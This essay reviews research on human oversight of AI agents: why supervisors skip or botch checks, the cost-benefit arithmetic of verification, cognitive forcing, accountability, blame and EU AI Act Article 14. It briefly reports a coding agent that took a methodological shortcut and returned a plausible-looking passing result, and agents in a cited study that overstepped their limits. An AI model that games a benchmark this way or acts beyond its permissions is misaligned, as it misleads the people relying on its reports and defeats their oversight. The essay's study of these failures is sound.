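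Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can bring them back to using it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies of paid forecasting, which found that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. But adjusting a good forecast may make it worse. Suppose an algorithm is off by 10 points on average and a person by 20. If half of all people choose the algorithm, the average error is 15. If the right to adjust raises that share to three-quarters and adds 2 points to the error of each adjusted forecast, the average falls to 14, but if it adds 4 points, the average rises to 15.5. Whether adjustment lowers the average error therefore depends on how much worse it makes the forecasts and how many people would otherwise have rejected the algorithm.

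Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reply that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. They describe mixed results from earlier studies. People preferred friends' recommendations to those of recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's. Other studies found people more willing to accept a computer's reasoning. Much of this is compatible with the 2015 result, because Dietvorst and colleagues claimed that people become averse to an algorithm after seeing it err. Their participants were more willing to use the model before they had watched it perform.

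Aversion may also depend on whether people think they can do the job themselves. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments lacked expert knowledge, and they went along with the model most of the time. If this is right, the clerk will lose patience fastest over dates, which she can read well herself, and may be most forgiving about the code, where she couldn't find a mistake.

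### Delegating is not the same as adopting

A person can decide to rely on an agent before or after seeing its output. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both choices in the same people, at trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The agents answered questions and did no office work, but each team had to pick two of them as teammates, at first knowing only their nicknames.

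In one phase of the game, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. A wrong answer lost points and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an agent in advance, so leaving it unmuted meant delegating to it without seeing its answer. In the other phase, the players agreed on their own answer, saw their two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice, which let them decide whether to adopt an output they had seen.

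Muting agents helped most teams, but they usually timed it badly. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have with their agents always active, and that teams gained 79 per cent of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. Some 73 per cent of mutings came later than the best moment, when an agent might already have lost the team points. Another 18 per cent came too early, by almost ten questions in a round of 20. One team muted an agent immediately after it gave a wrong answer with 90 per cent confidence, naming "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was Christ.

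Teams did better at adopting the agents' answers. They were right 42.8 per cent of the time before seeing those answers and 81.7 per cent afterwards. Always picking the better agent would have scored 77.6 per cent. In the published version of the paper, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7 per cent of their chances to take a correct suggestion, and that the agents misled them 1.5 per cent of the time. Those rates depend on the team's first answer, so they aren't comparable with an overreliance rate that counts all wrong outputs. These players had seen the agents make mistakes, yet when they had no answer, or weren't confident in it, they took an agent's answer 96.3 per cent of the time. That fits the idea that people reject an AI they have seen make mistakes only when they have an alternative.

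The two choices call for different evidence. Before the work, the clerk can judge the agent only by its record and what she knows of its method, so she needs to know how well it handles American invoices. Once she has the output, she can check a particular date against its letterhead. A muted agent's suggestions remained visible in the other phase, so a team could apply functional specificity by silencing an agent whose timing it distrusted and still using its suggestions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found a related preference in everyday life and work. People often described handing an AI much of a task while keeping authority over the important decisions.

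### Can the agent's confidence be accurate over a long task?

The players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments saw a confidence score for every suggestion, but the scores helped them little. Teams seldom relied on the scores to choose an answer, and when they did, they were right 52.3 per cent of the time. Different people had built the agents, so a score of 93 per cent from one did not mean the same as 93 per cent from another. On one question, an agent suggested carbon with 93 per cent confidence, while another suggested nitrogen, the correct answer, with 87 per cent. An office that uses agents from several suppliers will have the same problem.

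Even a single model's confidence scores only partly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews results on realistic factual questions and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. At that level, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent would also withhold more than half of its correct ones. An agent that asked the clerk instead would hand back at least 60 answers in every 100. The same scores work better for deciding what to check first. The labels that led the clerk to eight of the ten faults had an AUC of 0.83.

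Small errors in stated confidence matter more in long tasks than in single answers. Suppose a reconciliation takes 20 steps, every step has to be right, and the agent reports 98 per cent confidence at each one. If that figure is accurate and the errors are independent, the whole job will be right 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). If the true figure is 96 per cent, the job will be right only 44 per cent of the time. Overstating confidence by two points per step, which is too little for the clerk to notice, therefore overstates the chance that the whole job is right by 23 points.

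Real errors are not independent. An agent that checks its own totals may catch some of them, but one misread date near the start can spoil a dozen later steps, each of which may get a high score because it follows correctly from the wrong date. A supervisor who looks only at low-scoring steps would miss most of the damage. She needs a score for the whole result, and a developer can test such a score only against many finished jobs whose correct outcomes are known.

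A record of the agent's results by type of work would not depend on the agent's estimate of its own reliability. Lee and See advise designers to show past performance, and cite a study in which teaching air traffic controllers how reliable a decision aid was in specific situations made their trust in it more appropriate. Gor and colleagues similarly recommend showing users where an AI has succeeded and failed in each domain. The clerk, for example, could see a note above the table that the agent misdated 19 of the last 50 American invoices. Somebody has to check those 50 invoices first, and an update to the model can make the count out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out that an update can lead people to accept or reject the wrong outputs even when it makes the system more accurate overall.

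## The case for making checks cheap and worthwhile

Suppose the clerk has learned that her agent misdated 19 of the last 50 American invoices. She may still approve the next one without looking, because the original is in another system and a late payment usually costs the company very little. On the economic view of supervision, people who skip checks are often making a reasonable trade-off like this one. Urging them to take more care doesn't change the trade-off, but a quicker check or a bigger reward for finding the error might.

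### When a check is worth making

A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

- p = the chance that the output is wrong
- d = the chance that the check finds the error, if there is one
- L = the loss avoided by finding it
- c = the cost of checking

In this invented example, a bookkeeper uses an agent to prepare payments, and one payment in 50 is wrong. Comparing a payment with its invoice exposes half of the errors, and each error caught in time saves $500. Each check is therefore worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $500, or $5, on average. If her time costs $40 an hour, she should make a check that takes six minutes ($4) but skip one that takes 15 minutes ($10).

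| | Chance of error | Loss she bears | Value of the check to her | $4 check | $10 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2% | $500 | $5.00 | Make it | Skip it |
| More reliable agent | 0.5% | $500 | $1.25 | Skip it | Skip it |
| She bears a tenth of the loss | 2% | $50 | $0.50 | Skip it | Skip it |

In the second row, a better agent gets one payment in 200 wrong. Each wrong payment costs as much as before, but the $4 check is no longer worth making. It would be worth making only if an error cost more than $1,600. Per 1,000 payments, the old agent cost $9,000 ($5,000 in missed errors and $4,000 in checks), while the new one costs $2,500 with no checks. Skipping the check is sensible as long as the one-in-200 estimate is accurate. It becomes risky if the agent moves on to larger payments or unfamiliar invoices and the bookkeeper keeps relying on that estimate.

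The third row shows how the interests of a supervisor and her employer can differ. The company would like her to spend six minutes on each payment, but for her the check is worth only 45 seconds. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of this choice, gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs. It also counts the time a worker spends redoing a task after finding an error, which the simple rule leaves out. If redoing the task takes the bookkeeper an hour, the check is worth 0.01 × ($50 − $40), or ten cents, to her. If it takes more than an hour and a quarter, she is better off not checking.

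In the model, each further check can also cost more than the last, because a first look catches the obvious errors and later checks may need a full recalculation or an expert. Suppose that phoning the supplier as well would raise the bookkeeper's chance of finding an error from 50 to 90 per cent. The extra 40 points are worth $4, so the call is worthwhile only if it takes less than six minutes.

An employer can narrow the gap by making her answer for more of the loss, though that is unfair if she has no power to stop the agent. The employer can also make time for checking by counting it as part of her job and giving her fewer payments to process. Six minutes of checking is then a small burden. If she still has to clear the same number of payments by five o'clock, she has to make up the six minutes in the evening.

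### Making the check easier than the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task.

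Across five studies, 731 online workers saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggested exit, which was correct 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route through the maze as an explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

| Change | Mazes | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight the AI's route | Easy (10 × 10) and medium (25 × 25) | No clear change |
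| Highlight the AI's route | Hard (50 × 50) | Fell |
| Give the route in words instead of highlighting it | Medium and hard | Rose |
| Pay $0.50 for each correct maze instead of $0.01 | Hard | Fell |

The written routes ("left, left, up") were no better than no explanation, presumably because people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. In a small extra test, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

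The fifth study measured how much people valued the saved effort. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for a maze that also included its explanation. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum over five choices to find how much each person would give up for the explanation. On average, people gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

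The bonus result is the clearest evidence for the rule, because only the payoff changed. The results on explanations are harder to interpret, because a highlighted route is quicker to check than a bare answer and also makes a mistake easier to see, which lowers c and raises d together. The explanations were also unusually helpful, since every wrong answer came with a visible illegal move. When an agent misreads a date, its explanation may contain no visible error. "The invoice is due on 3 April" looks just as plausible if the supplier meant 4 March.

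An explanation can therefore be easy to read but do little to help someone check the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) makes a similar distinction between sources, which make an answer easier to verify, and explanations, which may only make it feel complete. For the bookkeeper, a link that opens the original invoice at the due date would probably be more useful than a paragraph on how the agent read it.

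Some people would rather not check individual outputs at all. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In terms of the rule, they wanted a good estimate of p so that they wouldn't have to check the prediction for every patient.

### Making people think before they accept

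Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Cognitive forcing functions do this by interrupting a quick judgement at the moment of decision and pushing the person to reason it through. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with a simulated AI that gave advice about food. The 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In one design, participants had to click to see its suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. Other participants saw the suggestion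 and an explanation at once, or worked without AI.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Accepted the AI's whole suggestion when it was wrong | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI when people chose an ingredient, but the reduction for the whole decision was not statistically significant. Even with forcing, people who saw a wrong suggestion did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for an answer first over a 30-second wait.

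Forcing improved people's answers when the AI was wrong, but their accuracy across all the meals barely changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people rely less on correct suggestions. The simple rule leaves out this kind of mistake. Suppose the bookkeeper's $5 check also leads her to reject one correct payment in 20, and each rejection costs $20 in wasted work. That reduces the check's value by 98 cents, so even the six-minute version is barely worth its cost.

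Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it slower or harder to rely on the AI. A person who has to wait 30 seconds whatever she does can use that time to think without any further delay. Her decision whether to check an answer therefore depends on how much more effort it takes to check it than to accept it.

People's dislike of forcing was milder than later accounts suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests forcing designs on an AI's plans for a writing task, says people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In Buçinca and colleagues' data, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). But when asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they gave average ratings of 3.62 with forcing and 3.78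 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence of a trade-off was correlational. People tended to do better on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system less.

The benefit also depended on whether participants enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 per cent among those who did. Among the rest it went from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

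Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They did particularly little for people who disliked effortful thinking. In another study it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but showing the whole solution worked better. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that some researchers have found forcing may make automation bias worse.

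Forcing is also harder to apply to an agent's work than to a picture of a meal. A person can guess which ingredient has the most carbohydrate in a few seconds, but a clerk who has to give her own answer before seeing the agent's reconciliation has to do the reconciliation herself. Asking her to give her own answer on one small point, such as whether she expects a refund from a particular supplier, would be more practical.

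### What checking costs at work

People who use agents describe much the same trade-off. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they answer approval prompts, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Many respondents took more care when an error seemed more likely or more harmful. Seventy-seven per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. Eighty-two per cent were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. A third had become less careful over time, and 21 per cent approved requests by default.

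Several interviewees talked about the time and effort that checking takes. One said that reading every request would defeat the point of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read none of the code and test it afterwards. In the survey, 42 per cent said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

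About 62 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, whatever the task, so not every decision was a trade-off. A fixed limit like this saves the supervisor from weighing each request, and may be sensible when the possible loss is very large and hard to estimate.

These self-reports are sometimes inconsistent. In the same survey, 70 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully. People with strong views about agents may be overrepresented, because Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media. They also warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than a considered preference. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. He may have learned that they were safe, or he may have stopped reading them, in which case he would also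 approve a dangerous one.

Checking an agent while it works can be hard. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company and found that waiting seldom felt like free time. Ten often watched for errors, and one stopped a run after noticing the agent looking in the wrong folder. But most found the trace hard to follow, and watching it often felt like a waste of time. Eleven had switched to other work while they waited.

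Pu and colleagues then built a side chat that lists choices the agent has made without instructions, such as a formula or a page layout. Sixteen employees used agents to make videos or small web tools, both with and without the side chat. They typically waited a little over a minute for the agent. With the side chat, they spent 13 per cent of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35 per cent without it, and six noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. However, their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. The side chat made it easier to find choices to check, but people then had to think about those choices. Pu and colleagues did not measure how many errors people found, so it is unclear whether the extra effort was worthwhile.

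One survey gives a rough estimate of the total time involved. In October 2026, the business publication Founder Reports surveyed 2,052 US employees who used AI at work at least once a week, and it reported the results in an article carried by Boston 25 News. About 32 per cent said they spent three hours or more a week training, overseeing, checking and fixing AI, and 8 per cent said they spent more than ten. Among managers, 41 per cent reported at least three hours, compared with 25 per cent of staff who managed nobody. If these figures are right, much of the checking falls to people whose time is expensive, which raises c.

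Founder Reports wrote the article itself, relied on respondents' own estimates and does not explain how it recruited them. Its totals include time spent instructing the AI and fixing its work, so the time spent on checking alone must be lower. The article also cites a 2026 report by SHRM, a human resources association, in which directors and more senior staff spent six hours a week correcting AI output, twice as long as individual contributors.

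Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers about AI agents. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 63 per cent rarely or never let agents finish a task without human intervention, and 82 per cent were concerned about the accuracy of information from agents. This suggests that people often step in, but "intervention" could mean anything from one click to an hour of testing.

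None of these surveys measured how many errors people found in the time they spent checking, so they can't show whether the checks were worth making. A company could find out by planting a few known errors in an agent's work, timing the checks and counting how many of those errors people caught.

### Checks that miss the error

The economic view explains why people decide not to check an AI's work. It is less useful when they check, find no errors and wrongly conclude that the work is sound, as many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did.

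But people have to guess d. Suppose the bookkeeper compares each payment with the agent's own summary of the invoice and thinks this exposes half of the errors. It actually exposes one in 20, because the summary usually repeats the agent's mistake. She spends $4 on a check worth 50 cents, then approves the payment with more confidence than before. If the company made this check quicker, or made her pay for more of the loss, she would probably do it more often and still miss nearly all the errors.

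In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants judged a chatbot's answers and had fact-checking tools available. Although 87 per cent used at least one tool, overreliance persisted. Some people never checked, and others asked the same chatbot to confirm its answer.

In a study by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those in which the agent overstepped its limits. The approvals alone don't show whether people skipped the check or read the request and missed the problem.

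Changing the reward could help show whether people miss errors because checking isn't worth the effort or because they don't know what to look for. In the first case, paying them more should help, as it did in the mazes, where anyone with enough time could see that a route went through a wall. In the second, more pay may only lead them to repeat the same useless check. The programmers who missed the refund error in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment probably needed a better test more than a bigger reward.

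## The case for giving supervisors authority and protection

A supervisor who finds a fault still has to act on it, and at work that can be harder than finding it. Suppose the clerk notices at half past five that the agent has classed a local supplier as foreign. The books close at six, and her manager, who chose the agent, has told the directors how much time it saves. Stopping the agent would prevent a wrong posting if she is right, but would make the accounts late for nothing if she is mistaken. On this view, people challenge a machine when they have the standing, time and expertise to do so, and when nobody will punish them for a delay or an honest mistake.

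A formal right to object is of little use to supervisors who lack the time and training to exercise it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the operators lacked training. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three pilots. Reviewers in offices face milder but more constant pressure. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time, productivity targets and hierarchy push them to accept the AI's output routinely.

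A simple rule shows how punishing delay affects the clerk. If she thinks only about the blame she might get, she should stop the agent when

q > D ÷ (D + M)

- q = her estimate of the chance that the output is wrong
- D = the blame for stopping work that was right
- M = the blame for letting through work that was wrong

If a supervisor gets the same blame for stopping the agent needlessly as for letting an error through, she stops it only when she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. But suppose a needless stop costs the company $50 and a wrong posting costs it $500. The company would want her to stop the agent whenever the chance of an error exceeded 9 per cent. When the chance is between 9 and 50 per cent, stopping the agent is better for the company, but she is less likely to be blamed if she keeps quiet.

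Her manager could close this gap by cutting the blame for a needless stop to a tenth of its current level. Making the blame for a missed error ten times as heavy would have the same effect in the formula, but it would also punish a clerk who could not have seen the error.

### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh reached a similar view through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did ordinary laboratory tasks. The research institute Data & Society published their findings in July 2026. They conclude that a supervisor needs to know enough about what the agent can do, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over its behaviour and have the chance to intervene in time. The clerk, for instance, has to know that the agent can confuse bank charges with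 overpayments and be able to see how it classed this supplier. She also needs a setting that keeps it from posting without her consent, and enough time before six o'clock to correct it.

In the products observed, builders put most effort into intervention and sometimes control. A confirmation prompt is often easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

One benchmark run shows why the other conditions matter. The laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a light switched on and off, and software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' movement with the light on and off. The accepted method was to calculate both average speeds for each fly, then average across the group.

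The agent returned a tidy file with figures within the benchmark's tolerance, so the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had skipped the separate averages and used the figures from one fly with plenty of labelled data for the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". If the agent had picked an unusually slow fly, the same shortcut would have produced a wrong answer.

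To find the shortcut, someone had to know why the separate averages mattered and have time to investigate a passing score. These scientists had the knowledge and the time, and finding failures was their job, so reporting one didn't embarrass anyone or make them miss a deadline. Someone using the same agent to finish a paper by Friday might have accepted the score. Passi and Singh did not compare laboratories with and without the four conditions, so their fieldwork makes the argument plausible but doesn't show how much each condition helps.

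Reviewing the finished run is an example of post-hoc auditing, one of three oversight practices that Passi and Singh describe. It can be slow. In a study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Real-time monitoring means watching for trouble while the agent works. For a task about how flies walk, Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. If the two lines did not alternate, something had already gone wrong. This quick check could miss subtler faults. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent moving data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks plausible.

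Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the work starts. The team debated how much of the scientific method to put in the agent's instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions. Very detailed ones could "smuggle a solution", as the project's supervisor put it, so that the agent would seem to have worked out something the scientists had told it.

All three practices take time, and Passi and Singh want employers to provide it. They recommend that employers name in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials, order a rerun or contest its output, and count this work as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload.

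### Who takes the blame

When employers make a supervisor responsible for an AI worker without providing the means to control it, the supervisor may become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, people wrongly blame the operator nearest to an automated system for its failure, even though the operator had limited control over what it did, and this protects the technology's reputation.

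One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down, and backup pumps started automatically. But workers had left valves on the backup pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. A relief valve had also opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water was draining away.

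The operators couldn't measure the cooling water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. With many alarms going off, they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. The managers had also told workers to cut corners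 when testing the valves to save time and money.

Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish suggests that operators are most at risk of being blamed just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the cause.

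Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. It shows how blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often it does, or whether workers who expect unfair blame become less willing to object. They might object more to protect themselves. More worryingly, they might only pretend to check the work, because their signature would serve as evidence that they had checked it.

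### Does having to answer for the result help?

Experiments suggest that it is better to hold supervisors accountable than not, despite the danger of unfair blame, at least where people can find the error. Most of these experiments count two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation failed to report it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite other evidence.

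*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how often people miss events that an automated aid misses, and follow its wrong instructions, when they don't have to justify what they do. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students using it missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges on the same screen were always right.

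Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made students in flight simulations of this kind accountable by requiring them to justify their strategies and results. Cummings reports that accountable students made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. Errors fell when students were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but accountability for narrower parts of the task did not have the same benefit. A manager who asks a clerk only how quickly she closed the books is holding her accountable for speed, which discourages checking.

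*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task with 52 students. They made more identification errors with an aid that was 60 per cent reliable than with one that was 80 per cent reliable, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar result for students and pilots. This could mean that a sense of accountability makes people careful,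 or that careful people say they feel accountable. Imposing accountability may have made no difference because US regulations already make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give that pilot final authority over it.

There is little research on accountability in work with automation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies. He then ran an experiment in which 40 people played a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the others believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with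 the task and the interface.

Older research on people judging other people suggests when accountability works. A review that Wilkins describes found that accountability helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know their audience. If the clerk doesn't learn that she is responsible until a wrong payment has gone out, it is too late for her to check it. If she knows that her manager is proud of the agent, accepting its work may be the easiest decision to explain.

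The students in these simulations also had accurate gauges, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, so they could find the errors once they had a reason to look.

### Psychological safety

People are also more likely to raise a problem if they expect colleagues to take it well. Psychological safety is the belief that one can ask questions, raise concerns and admit mistakes without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson's 1999 research on work teams found that people who felt this way were more likely to speak up, report errors and ask for feedback. A later analysis of 117 studies linked psychological safety to information sharing, learning and creativity.

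The clerk takes a risk when she tells her manager that the agent he chose has made a mess of the supplier accounts, or when she asks colleagues to wait while she checks. The agent can't humiliate her for questioning its work, so psychological safety should matter most when a challenge affects other people.

*Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm, 56 per cent of whom used AI tools in their work. For each extra point on the psychological safety scale, the odds of using AI were 30 per cent higher. A full point is a large difference, because the standard deviation was 0.61. If 56 per cent of people with an average score used AI, the result implies that about 60 per cent of those one standard deviation above average did. Among those who used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often they used it or how long they had been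 using it. The results were similar across job levels, years of experience and regions.

The survey covered one firm at one time and relied on employees' self-reports. It can't show whether feeling safe led people to try AI or whether something else, such as confidence with technology, explains both. More importantly for supervision, Reich and colleagues asked whether people used AI tools, but not whether they had ever rejected an output, stopped a task or reported a fault.

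There is little direct evidence about people challenging AI at work. Reich and colleagues compare their results with a survey that measured whether teachers intended to keep using AI, and cite another on anxiety and withdrawal when employers introduce AI quickly. These outcomes are different from challenging an AI's work. People who readily report human errors can reasonably be expected to report an agent's errors too, but the survey results do not establish this. To find out, researchers would have to promise some teams that nobody would be penalized for stopping work unnecessarily, and compare how much faulty work each team rejected.

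### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has put part of this view into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but software that only matches invoices normally would not. The table shows how the main requirements apply to a recruiter who supervises an applicant-ranking agent.

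| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | She knows that it handles career breaks badly and can see when its rankings shift |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept its shortlist too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 is a rank or a probability |
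| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | She can halt it before it sends rejection letters |

These requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. Article 26 also requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Support could reasonably include time, but the Act does not specify how much time a recruiter should have for each applicant. Neither article protects the recruiter from her manager's annoyance if she stops the agent and turns out to be wrong.

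Warning people about automation bias may achieve little by itself. The students in Skitka's simulation knew that their aid could fail, and on average they thought it gave the right instruction 82 per cent of the time, when it was actually right 94 per cent of the time. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Underestimating the aid did not make them compare each instruction with the gauges, as they needed to.

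None of these duties applies yet. An amending law has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

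Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people could not. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes the resulting pattern as rubber-stamp oversight.

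Green argues that people overseeing software miss errors, and that a rule requiring their oversight, though meant to protect the public, can also make bad software easier to buy. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy software that often flags honest claimants as fraudsters. When critics object, the office replies that a caseworker will make every final decision. That answers the objection on paper, so the purchase goes ahead. If the caseworker rarely overrules the software, honest claimants still lose their benefits. The vendor and the office can both say that a person was in charge, which puts the caseworker in Elish's crumple zone.

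One reply to doubts about human oversight is that much of the evidence against it comes from people with little knowledge and nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that found it used online workers on unfamiliar tasks. The few studies that found bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. This gives some support to the demand for competent overseers. But expertise, motivation and task difficulty varied together in these studies, so expertise alone may not explain the difference. An expert caseworker with 60 files to clear by five o'clock may also have little chance to use what she knows.

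Defenders of Article 14 can also argue that it requires much more than a person at the end of the process. It puts duties on the people who build the system, and it requires effective oversight, which a caseworker with no time to read the files can hardly provide. The Act's weakness is that it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply a manual, a warning and a stop button, and an employer could appoint a trained supervisor, without either knowing whether she would notice a bad decision.

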